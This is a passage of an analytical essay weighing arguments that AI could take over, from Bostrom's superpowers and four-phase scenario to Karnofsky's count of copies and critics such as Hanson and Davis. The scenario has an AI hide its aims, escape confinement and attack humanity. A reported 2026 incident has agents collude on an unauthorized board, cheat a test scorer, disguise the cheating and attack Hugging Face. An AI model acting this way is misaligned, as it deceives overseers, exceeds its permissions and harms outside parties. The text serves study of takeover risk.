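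The civilization-wide standard is so demanding that a system can be extremely powerful without having any superpower. An AI that produced 40% of the world's output would not have the economic productivity superpower, because everyone else together would still produce more, yet its owner would be by far the richest in history.

Bostrom concludes that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time. For the tasks with the civilization-wide standard, simple arithmetic shows why. Let *a* and *b* be the research capabilities of two AIs and *r* that of everyone else. If both had the technology research superpower, then

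*a* > *b* + *r* and *b* > *a* + *r*.

Adding the two inequalities and canceling gives 0 > 2*r*, which is impossible because the rest of the world's research capability cannot be negative.

With the other tasks, the conclusion depends on which agents the comparison includes. Two AIs might both be able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. Both have the social manipulation superpower if they are compared only with the people they want to influence, but at most one has it if each must also outdo the other. Bostrom allows for the first comparison in a note on page 279, which says that it may sometimes be useful to define a superpower relative to a limited field, such as all of human civilization but not the other AI. Each AI could then outmatch humanity without having a decisive strategic advantage, because the other might be able to stop it.

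The relative standard is also the main reason Bostrom cares how fast a takeoff would be (p. 104). If one project becomes superintelligent long before any other, it has no serious rivals to exceed. He estimated how long after the first country a second one developed each of six twentieth-century military and space technologies, including the fission bomb and satellite launches (p. 80). The gaps ranged from one to 60 months.

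One project can gain a large lead over another even when their takeoffs overlap. In Bostrom's example on page 82, a takeoff lasts a year. The AI takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than people's work does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leading project starts six months before its rival, so it reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. The example assumes that the rival cannot narrow the gap by copying the leader's ideas, though elsewhere in the chapter he recognized such copying as a real possibility.

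### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence would be good at different things. A speed superintelligence would think several orders of magnitude faster than a person (p. 53). At 10,000 times human speed, a mind could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

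A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current system (p. 54). Bostrom illustrates this with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientific genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. He warns that such a collective need not be wise. It could excel at business and invention and still destroy itself by ignoring a serious risk.

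A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter (p. 56). Bostrom describes its intelligence as at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Some elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, so he attributes much of the human advantage to how the brain is organized.

The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach. A speed superintelligence is best suited to long chains of steps that must happen in order, and a collective one to work that its members can divide up, such as designing the parts of a spacecraft. Bostrom thinks that quality superintelligence might be the most capable form, in a vague sense, because some problems may be too deep for any number of ordinary minds to solve (p. 58). As an analogy, he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could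 write a book equal to Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

Their indirect reach, however, is the same, because any of the three could in time develop the technology to create the other two. By that reasoning, present-day humanity also has the same indirect reach, provided it can eventually build any form of superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, but notes that a superintelligence of one form could create the others more quickly than people could create any of them.

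Indirect reach is therefore a poor guide to who would win a conflict, because it leaves out how long things take and whether anyone interferes. Bostrom's discussion of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, shows most clearly why interference matters. He asks what abilities a singleton would need to colonize a large part of the universe if it were patient, careful about risks to its survival, and free of intelligent opponents (p. 100). He answers that it would need very few. Humanity's present technology would be more than enough, and he suggests that the stone axes and fire of 20,000 years ago might have been enough too (p. 104). But humanity lacks unity and patience. An AI among rivals would lack at least the unity, so it could not count on having time to build every ability it was missing.

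### From one superpower to the others

A full superintelligence would have all six superpowers, but Bostrom also considers a system that starts with only one (p. 95). A system that starts with intelligence amplification can make itself more intelligent and then acquire the other five. One that starts with strategizing might devise a plan to become more intelligent, for instance by becoming the system that human programmers most want to improve. He later mentions that strategizing and social manipulation together would also be enough to get the rest (p. 99).

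In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, a reader who thought intelligence amplification was the most important superpower extended this reasoning to the remaining tasks. A system with superhuman social skills could get human AI researchers to help it. One that excelled at hacking or economic productivity could obtain a lot of money and, with ordinary social skills, hire researchers. One that excelled at technology research could sell its inventions if it understood the economy well enough. The reader thought all of this would take only human-level strategizing.

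Each of these routes requires some competence outside the system's specialty. A machine that could design anything but did not understand money or people would have no way to sell its designs or hire anyone. But Bostrom believed that creating a machine with any one of the superpowers was probably an "AI-complete" problem, meaning as hard as building general intelligence (p. 93). If so, a machine with one superpower would probably have at least fair ability in the other areas, which is all that most of these routes require.

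Bostrom allowed for two exceptions. A very large group of human-like minds might have the economic productivity superpower without being good at strategy, much as a rich country can have a foolish foreign policy. A specialized engineering AI might be superb at one kind of technology that makes many others possible, and have no other skills. But Bostrom was unsure that the second exception was realistic (p. 95). To be truly superhuman at technology research, the system might need a wide range of abilities, including understanding vague requests, predicting how a design would behave in actual use, dealing with unexpected faults and obtaining materials.

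If a purely technical system of this kind is possible, it doesn't fit the bootstrapping argument well. A government could use it to develop new weapons and might gain a decisive strategic advantage, but the system itself would have neither a plan for taking power nor the skills to make one.

Acquiring the other superpowers could also be slow. Another reader in the same discussion pointed out that much of the knowledge needed for these tasks is not in books. Governments, armies and companies keep important information secret, and a system might get access only as people came to trust it. Projects that rely on trial and error also take time, and a competing project might take off in the meantime. This reader also thought that a system planning to redesign itself might put off learning most skills, since a new architecture could force it to learn them again. If so, the order in which a system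 acquires superpowers could matter a good deal, with intelligence amplification coming first and the rest only after its design had settled.

### The takeover scenario

Bostrom combines the tasks in a four-phase scenario (pp. 95–97). He supposes that a machine superintelligence wants to seize power and has no equals yet.

| Phase | What happens | Superpowers used |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it | None yet |
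| Recursive self-improvement | The AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, and its abilities grow very quickly | Intelligence amplification, which the AI uses to develop the others |
| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, may hide its abilities and aims, gets out of any confinement and gathers resources | Strategizing and technology research; social manipulation or hacking; possibly economic productivity |
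| Overt implementation | The AI no longer needs secrecy and pursues its goals openly | Technology research; or social manipulation and hacking, if the AI takes over existing institutions or weapons |

Everything after the second phase depends on how far intelligence amplification can go. Bostrom models this with his formula for the rate of improvement, effort divided by recalcitrance. Let *I* be the AI's intelligence. If the AI does all the work on itself and its effort equals its intelligence, then

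d*I*/d*t* = *I* / recalcitrance.

When recalcitrance is constant, this gives exponential growth, with intelligence doubling at regular intervals (p. 76). If each improvement makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the right-hand side becomes *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the right-hand side is constant, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Only the second case is an explosion in the dramatic sense, although the machine improves itself in all three.

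Bostrom works through a version of the dramatic case in which people keep helping. Suppose that their effort stays at a constant level *c*, that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, and that the AI's capacity doubles every 18 months before it contributes anything itself. Once it contributes, the equation is

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

At the crossover, the AI's effort equals that of the people, so the total effort has doubled. The AI's capability next doubles in 7.5 months, rather than the nine it would take if total effort then stayed constant, because the AI's own effort keeps growing. The AI becomes a thousand times more capable in just under 18 months, and at 18 months the equation gives infinity, though physical limits would stop the growth before then. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration and concedes that nobody knows how recalcitrance would behave at this stage (p. 77).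 He thought a slow takeoff less likely than a fast or moderate one, but did not rule it out.

In the third phase, the AI needs a plan that will still work once people respond to it. Bostrom assumes that it would not choose a plan so poor that people today could foresee its failure (p. 96), which excludes many science fiction stories in which humanity wins. But he allows in a note that the AI might rationally take a gamble with a high chance of failing if it had no better option (p. 277).

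The AI then has to affect the physical world. It might take control of robots and automated laboratories by hacking, persuade people to work for it, or pay for services with money it made online. The phase diagram on page 96 puts economic productivity in parentheses, presumably because an AI that could steal what it needed or persuade people to help would not need to earn money.

The fourth phase might begin with an attack on humanity using weapons that the AI had developed in secret. Bostrom also considers an AI that takes over political processes, manipulates financial markets or seizes existing weapons. These methods would not require it to invent anything, but he thinks they could be unnecessarily slow. An AI that was certain no one could stop it might not attack at all, and people might still die because its construction projects destroyed their habitat.

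Bostrom did not put much weight on the scenario's details, because a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human can. A human-designed scenario can at best set a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently the superintelligence would reach its goals (p. 99). This makes the scenario hard to refute. If a critic shows that one step would fail, a defender can reply that the AI would find another way. The reply is reasonable if the AI is far better at strategizing than its opponents, but the scenario is not evidence that it would be.

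On page 98, Bostrom also presents a more specific scenario from Yudkowsky, in which an AI with internet access designs a powerful new technology and gets people to do the first physical work. He notes that only the AI's technology research has to be superhuman. Finding someone who can be persuaded to follow simple instructions takes only ordinary human skill. The strategy needs only human-level skill too, since a human thought of it. If the AI started out in a box, it would also need social manipulation or hacking, and if it were bad at both, it might have to improve its intelligence first.

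The example supports Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence's power lies in its brain and not its hands, since one willing helper might be enough (p. 99). But success then depends heavily on technology research. His own note about experiments raises a problem, because an AI that cannot get the design right by modeling alone will need repeated tests, which take time and equipment and give people more chances to notice. The human-level plan also depends on secrecy, because once people discovered it, the AI would face intelligent opponents and might lose if it were no better at strategy than they are.

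## The case from numbers without superhuman skill

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI is superhuman at technology research and ordinary at everything else. Other writers have argued that AI systems could take control without being superhuman at any task. Each system would be about as capable as a skilled person, but there would be a great many copies, and they might think faster than people and act together.

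### Copied workers and superorganisms

The argument comes from economics. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't much care whether there are more people like her. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she may agree if the copy could earn enough for a life she considers worth living, even if it had to borrow to buy its own computer. If there are a few such lawyers and no one stops them, copying will drive down the pay for legal work, and a large share of all contract lawyers could end up as copies of one woman. None of them has to be a better lawyer than she was. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job.

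Hanson did not expect uploads to seize power. He compared the worry to asking what would happen if short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. Many groups could take over by force if their members coordinated, but they rarely try, because their members have friends outside the group and know the winners might turn on one another next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised letting uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, and warned against treating them as property.

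Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, was more worried, because he considered what a group of related uploads could do if its members were willing to be deleted for shared aims. He called such a group a superorganism. He thought it might multiply its output severalfold by deleting tired members and replacing them with rested copies. Copies start with the same values, but experience may change them, so the group would also keep its members loyal by replacing each one before its values had time to drift.

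A government could staff its army, civil service and police with copies of one carefully tested mind, and might have enough of them to assign one to every other resident. Shulman also imagined a war in which a first strike destroys the enemy completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary citizens would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would lose copies it could soon replace, so it might be willing to attack.

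The same loyalty could help keep the peace by letting two states that distrust each other enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent programs in general, not only to uploads.

### Karnofsky's estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on the blog Cold Takes. He began with Bostrom's argument from superpowers, which he said many readers might already find convincing. But he thought AI could defeat humanity without superpowers, because systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. He asked readers to imagine a huge and growing population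 of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He defended the view again in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023).

He estimated the size of the population from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI would need. Training a system takes far more computing than running it for a short time, so whoever can afford to train one can afford to run many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Then

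10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

10¹⁶ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year) ≈ 317 million years.

An owner who used as much computing power to run the system as to train it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky writes that this is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces and reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about five billion.

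The number of copies depends on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy, and both figures are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure with his training compute reduces the number of copies to about 32 million. He says that her central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his own, which requires more than ten times as much training compute as he assumes. His training figure of 10³⁰ operations is already about ten times her central estimate of what will be available in 2036, the fairly early date he assumes. He also supposes, for simplicity, that human-level AI arrives as one system from one training run, which Cotra's report does not predict.

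The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run 317 million copies at a time. If it took 100 days, the computers must have been faster and could run about 1.2 billion. Those copies could run for longer than 100 days, as long as someone kept paying for them. Copies would not need to sleep, so if each works all 168 hours of the week, 317 million of them put in as many hours as 1.3 billion people with 40-hour jobs.

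Karnofsky's conclusion still needs more copies than this, because he is worried about a population in the same range as humanity's, or larger. Going from 317 million copies to five billion takes a 16-fold increase, or four doublings. He suggests that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Better software might make some of these doublings quick, but the rest could depend on how fast people build chip factories and power stations.

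Each copy's abilities matter more than the exact number of copies. Karnofsky assumes a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. If it could do only four-fifths of that work, none of the copies could do the remaining fifth, and adding a hundred million more would not help.

He also assumes that the copies coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason", so that he can ask what would happen next. He says little about how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

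Karnofsky agrees that people could make a takeover harder by switching off the servers, but he doubts that this would prevent one. The AIs might persuade or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or pretend to do a company's work while using its computers for their own purposes. One protected site could house a large population of AIs that makes money, recruits more people and develops weapons. He also thinks that using less AI would not necessarily be safer, because it would leave a lot of computing power available to the first system that got loose and copied itself.

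In these plans, many workers of human ability do most of the tasks on Bostrom's list. The copies might also have a superpower as a group. Five billion copies that out-produced everyone else would meet Bostrom's standard for economic productivity, though no single copy would come close. Karnofsky's argument doesn't require superhuman individuals, but a large enough population could still be what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

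### Learning and management

Karnofsky counts the copies as if they were separate workers. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that they could also pool what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its parts. Copies can share knowledge by averaging their changes to these weights, as Genewein and colleagues also describe. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they do this. At 50 bits a second, a person would need more than 600 years to convey that much by talking.

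According to the abstract of Hinton's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, sharing weights makes these systems millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, gave this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But a trillion bits need not contain many useful ideas. His argument also covers only how copies learn, not what they would do with the knowledge or whether they would cooperate.

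Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, describes what a company staffed entirely by copies would be like. Patel was only 25% sure that his description was roughly right. A company could copy its best engineer with all her skills and judgment, or copy a whole team that already works well together. Copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace its 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its software and handle every negotiation. A central version of him would send out specialized copies and absorb what they learned. It could do this by averaging their weights, as Hinton describes, by reading their summaries, or by editing particular facts into its own weights.

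Patel thought such companies would not have employees who work for their own ends instead of the company's. But he expected shareholders to have more trouble telling whether the AI managers were serving them, because the managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders roughly nothing. Patel was writing about business and mentions this only briefly, but it matters much more for a takeover, since owners who cannot tell what their company is doing are in a poor position to stop it.

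Patel also asked whether one automated company might absorb the whole economy. Companies tend to grow when it is cheaper to organize work internally than to buy it from outside, and copies would make internal work very cheap. He still thought a single giant company was not inevitable. A company learns from its profits and losses whether its plans are working, and one that grew too large could lose this feedback from the market.

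Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the essay, is skeptical of explanations that focus on intelligence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase drastically, but that is a poor summary of what happened. The same criticism applies to explanations that focus on the number of copies, because a country that suddenly gained 300 million engineers would soon run short of laboratories and factories.

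### Whether quantity can replace quality

Ten thousand people can find a lost child in a forest sooner than ten can, because each can search a different patch and whoever finds the child will know the search has succeeded. Bostrom expected a loosely organized group to do much worse at problems whose parts all depend on one another and that have no steps anyone can check separately (p. 58).

By this test, hacking suits a large group. The copies can search different programs for flaws and can usually tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Much paid work also divides easily. Strategizing is harder to divide, because the early steps of a plan depend on the later ones and no one can fully test the plan until opponents respond.

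But a problem too hard for any number of human-level minds is also too hard for people, so they cannot use its solution against the machines. The copies would only have to do better than governments and armies, which also consist of ordinary minds. Bostrom's distinction therefore matters most if people have a better AI on their side, or if a takeover depends on an invention that neither side can make.

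Speed may help with some of the work that copies cannot divide. One mind running ten times faster can do the steps in order and still finish sooner. Hanson noted, though, that early uploads would mostly work with ordinary people and with physical processes set up for human speeds, so running much faster might not be worth the extra hardware.

Patel's essay gives another reason not to spend all the available computing on more copies. He thought Google might do well to spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive alone, because a single good decision could be worth billions. If hard decisions justify that much computing, Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ operations a second may be too little for the most important work. At a hundred times that rate per copy, the same total computing would run only about three million copies.

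A demonstration that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives some evidence of how well small groups of current systems work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), all running Anthropic's model Claude, worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings in a forum. They closed 97% of a performance gap in over 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

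At 40 hours each, the two people would have worked 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The extra hours therefore explain some of the agents' success, and the comparison does not show how much was due to their skill. The task also had a measurable result, so the agents could tell when an idea had worked. Bostrom would expect a group to do well on this sort of problem.

More workers also help less once everyone is waiting for the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is Amdahl's law applied to an office. AIs trying to take over would presumably skip human review, but they might still have to wait for experiments and factories.

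### Whether copies share goals and errors

A large population of AIs might be divided, and systems belonging to different companies and governments could keep one another in check. Karnofsky thought this would not help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against that of humans. That follows from his premise, but the objection is that rival systems might not coordinate.

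Hanson doubted that even copies of one mind would stay united. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he noted that loyalty is often strong in teams and firms but much weaker in nations. People with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. For example, two drivers who both want to avoid a crash may swerve to the same side of the road and collide. Hanson accepted that copies with the same training would agree on values more easily, but saw no reason to expect unity across a whole civilization. He thought that property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits Shulman described, and more cheaply.

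He also saw a conflict between keeping copies alike and letting them learn. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be hard to merge into one mind. If the group keeps reverting to a master copy to prevent drift, it may lose much of what the other copies have learned. The averaging that Hinton describes works for identical networks, so it does not show that specialized copies could pool their skills as easily.

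Copies may also repeat one another's mistakes. In 1994, Hanson expected their similar thinking to be a disadvantage in creative trades, but thought many standardized workers might find it easier to build a reputation in contract law. He also guessed that an upload with a million copies would try hard to be different from the rest, as twins who grow up together do.

Companies now run enough agents for some of this to be visible. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one internal platform, one ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. That count does not show whether the agents were working together. OpenAI says its researchers often run coding agents in several sessions at once, but people still direct the work.

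An incident in July 2026 is more informative. OpenAI was testing agents in separate environments when about 1,200 of them began using an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators, including Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI. They published their results through METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

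According to Greenblatt's summary, one agent opened the board on July 8. More than 50 others posted on it within a few hours, and the group found a general way to cheat within four hours. The agents then ran joint projects for several days, and an agent with a larger budget directed many of these projects. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports more than 70,000 messages, an average of nearly 60 per agent.

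Hundreds of agents can therefore organize themselves quickly, even when their developer intends to keep them apart. These agents coordinated through written messages and did not need to share weights. Some deliberately ended their own runs to get information for what they called the "collective", which is close to the self-sacrifice Shulman described. But the most common reason for joining the attack was narrow, which was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. Having similar tests to pass was enough for the agents to work together without a shared plan for the world.

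The agents also shared a mistaken belief. After reading a paper about the test, they came to think that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, so they put a great deal of work into making their cheating look legitimate. They might have shared this belief even if they had not been copies, since they had the same paper and could read each other's messages.

Nearly all of the activity in the attack came from one internal OpenAI model, and about 5% came from another, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, about 500 of the agents on the board did not join the attack. Some may not have seen the relevant messages or may have been busy with something else. At least one, quoted in the *Brief independent investigation*, concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part.

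## Doubts that either list shows power

A machine could be fast, easy to copy and good at every test people set it, and still not gain power. The substrate inventory, the list of tasks and Karnofsky's count of copies all depend on the assumption that enough ability leads to power, and several critics think the arguments for this are weak. Much of the dispute is about how humans came to dominate the planet.

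### Elephants and mice

Bostrom argues that slightly better brains made people dominant, so much better minds should be more powerful still. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, replied that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without the same effect. He read Bostrom as saying that a superintelligence would compare to people as people compare to mice, and asked what would follow if it instead compared to us as an elephant does to a mouse. An elephant's brain weighs nearly five kilograms and a mouse's less than half a gram, yet elephants do not rule over mice.

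Davis also doubted that speed makes a machine more capable. If one computer runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can still do everything the faster one does, given ten times as long.

These objections apply to the substrate inventory, which counts size and speed as advantages. Davis says that nobody knows how such quantities relate to intelligence across animals, and that they seem to have little to do with differences between people. Even if the correlation Sotala cites between brain size and human intelligence is real, it may explain very little about why Einstein was exceptional.

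The Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied in detail in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), arguing that the gap between people and a superintelligence could be much larger than the gap between mice and elephants. At a million times human speed, which Bostrom thought physically possible, a group of AI scientists would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. Davis's slower computer would catch up eventually, but in a conflict the faster side can act before the slower side has finished thinking. This answer works for speed but not for size, since an elephant's brain is already about ten thousand times heavier than a mouse's.

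MIRI compared the fast machine to a person who could conceivably become dominant by traveling a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want. But the traveler brings working equipment, while the machine has only had more time to think. MIRI conceded that if a discovery required a large particle accelerator, the resources to build it might matter more than the speed of thought.

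It also pointed out that evolution would have had trouble producing the advantages Bostrom lists, such as copying a mind or moving it to a faster chip, so their absence in nature is little evidence about whether engineers could achieve them. This is a fair answer to Davis, but it also weakens Bostrom's argument, because if animals are a poor guide to digital minds, so is the success of humans over other animals.

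A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that both kinds of machine could exist. Today's supercomputers may be like elephants, which mice have little reason to fear, but a mouse that noticed elephants might suspect that people would come later.

Davis's objection applies less to the list of tasks, because a machine that can outplan and outpersuade everyone is powerful whatever its brain is like. MIRI argued along these lines, saying that Bostrom cares about intelligence as an ability to solve practical problems and shape the future, and that kinds of intelligence outside his six superpowers presumably matter less. This makes it almost true by definition that intelligence brings power, but it leaves open whether a bigger, faster machine would have this kind of intelligence, which Davis doubted.

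### Culture

Bostrom credits human success to better brains and to the culture those brains let people pass on. One comment on *Superintelligence 8* argued that culture accounts for most of that success. If passing on knowledge made humans powerful, it is natural to conclude that better ways of storing, finding and sharing knowledge bring power, but less clear that greater general intelligence does.

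This would favor the substrate inventory, since large memories, fast communication and shared learning all help pass on knowledge better. Research on cultural evolution gives the idea some support. Muthukrishna and Henrich, in *Innovation in the Collective Brain*, argue that innovations emerge from whole societies and social networks rather than from a talented few. *What Makes Us Smart* (2023) describes how larger, more diverse and better connected networks of minds innovate faster, and adds that cultural products such as counting systems and fractions make individuals better at solving problems. A population of digital minds could be very large and very well connected, but it might not be diverse if most of its members were copies.

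Other readers thought some mental ability must have come first. One listed three candidates: the use of symbols, which Terrence Deacon emphasized; recursion, as when one sentence contains another, which Noam Chomsky considered essential to language; and the ability to share goals and intentions, which Michael Tomasello studied. Another noted that early humans, unlike chimpanzees, spread across the planet long before anyone could write. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* also doubts that passing on knowledge was a uniquely human breakthrough. It is so useful that many ways of doing it have evolved, including teaching and imitation.

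Even so, being slightly better at it could have had an enormous effect. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what the last one knew and discovers *d* new things. Its knowledge then levels off at

*d* / (1 − *r*),

which is 10*d* if it keeps 90% and 100*d* if it keeps 99%. Now suppose that knowledge also helps people make discoveries, so that each thing they know leads on average to *g* new ones. Knowledge grows without limit once *r* + *g* is greater than 1. Of two species with nearly identical brains, the one just below this threshold would stagnate while the one just above it went on to build libraries.

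In a passage from *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), Hanson writes that humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture. He thought sharing culture plausibly has a threshold effect, so a small difference in brains could have been enough.

If he is right, the comparison between humans and chimpanzees is misleading, because people and machines would both be above the threshold. People could read a machine's research, whereas no chimpanzee can read ours. The machine might still learn much faster and keep its discoveries secret, so the advantages in memory and sharing would still matter. But human history would give little reason to expect another leap in power from more intelligence alone, and Bostrom's takeover scenario starts with an AI amplifying its intelligence.

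### Firms and states

People already form large, well-connected groups that are more powerful than any individual. Bach bases an objection on this in *How the Singularity of Artificial Intelligence Might Be Achieved, and Why It Does Not Matter* (2010). As Sotala summarizes it, corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents, and AI would make them more powerful without changing the situation qualitatively.

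The substrate inventory is vulnerable to Bach's objection because it mostly compares a machine with one human brain. A company, like a machine, can know more than any one person, work on many problems at once and outlive its founders. The objection is weaker against the list of tasks, because Bostrom's standard for a superpower already counts organizations among the machine's competitors.

Sotala replied that organizations have only a few of the advantages of digital minds. A company can hire more people, which is like adding processors, but it cannot make them think faster. It can use peer review to catch errors, but groups also introduce errors, such as groupthink. It cannot copy its best employee or give its staff new mental modules. As it grows, it becomes less efficient, and small interest groups inside it may divert it from its original goals. Sotala thought these last two problems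 might be the most serious.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* takes a position similar to Bach's. It argues that if organizations are already intelligent, people should worry about any whose motives are very unlike a human's. A reader replied that organizations are a poor comparison for AI because they suffer from severe diminishing returns.

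However, an organization could acquire the missing advantages by using digital minds. The automated company Patel described copies its best workers and still has shareholders. If people stayed in control of such companies, Bach might be roughly right, and AI would mostly add to the power of those who already had it.

The change would be greater if an organization no longer needed people. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire and officials who will come to work, and governments have fallen when enough of them refused. A state run by competent, loyal copies would not have this problem, which is a difference in kind, but Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united.

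### One project against the world

Hanson's other main doubt is about competition between projects. He and Yudkowsky debated it in 2008 on the blog they then shared, and again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson returned to it in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book. He found it plausible that machines would eventually do almost all mental tasks better than people, and that this could greatly speed up economic growth. But he found it implausible that there would be a "local" explosion, in which a small project with a tiny share of the world's resources becomes able to take over the world within weeks.

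Suppose the project begins with one ten-thousandth of everyone else's capacity to innovate. To catch up, it must double that capacity about 13 times relative to the rest of the world. If this takes four weeks, the capacity must double roughly every two days. When Hanson wrote, the world economy took about 15 years to double.

Self-improvement does not explain such a lead if rivals can do it too. In the most dramatic version of Bostrom's model,

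d*I*/d*t* = *kI*²,

where *k* measures how well a project turns its intelligence into further improvements. Starting from *I*₀, intelligence becomes infinite at time 1/(*kI*₀). A project that starts with more intelligence therefore gets there sooner. If the rest of the world pools its improvements and has ten thousand times the project's starting capacity, it gets there ten thousand times sooner. The project can win only if its *k* is more than ten thousand times larger. In reality, rivals don't share everything, so the handicap would be smaller. But the project would still need some advantage that others lacked and could not quickly copy.

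Hanson found no reason in Bostrom's substrate inventory to expect one project to pull ahead, because all software shares the listed strengths. This objection applies even if the inventory is accurate.

Hanson also objected to treating intelligence amplification as a single task. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, most of which use many specialized modules, so there is no one place to improve it. To become much better at mental tasks in general, a project would need better versions of thousands of modules. He thought this would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons could produce. He compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith making one in his forge.

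Muehlhauser reproduces a passage in which Hanson gives 15 reasons to doubt a local explosion. Hanson says that the high-level design of AI systems made only a modest difference in 60 years of research, that better algorithms seem to follow from better hardware, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. A reader complained that the works he cites support these statements much less strongly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

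In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson adds that innovation consists mostly of many small steps, with a few larger ones, and that no academic field progresses mainly in big jumps if progress is measured by how often researchers cite each paper. He also put human-level AI at least a century away. Progress since then makes that estimate look far too long, but his argument about competition does not depend on the date.

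Yudkowsky's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement suggests a reply. Past economic growth came from people whose brains stayed about the same, so it may be a poor guide to a system that becomes a better researcher with each improvement. This is a reason to expect faster progress, but not progress in only one place. J. Storrs Hall, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, predicted that once AI clearly worked, money and talent would pour into the whole field, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers demonstrated their airplane in Paris.

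A project might get far ahead anyway if it crossed some threshold first. Hanson allowed for this with uploads, because an upload that almost works is not very useful, and the first one that fully works could bring a sudden gain. Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart depends on a similar threshold, because the leader's progress speeds up greatly once its AI does most of the project's work.

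Hanson's objection is also weaker against the argument from numbers. If AI systems all over the economy cooperated against people, none of the companies that built them would need to be ahead of the others.

### The pace of self-improvement

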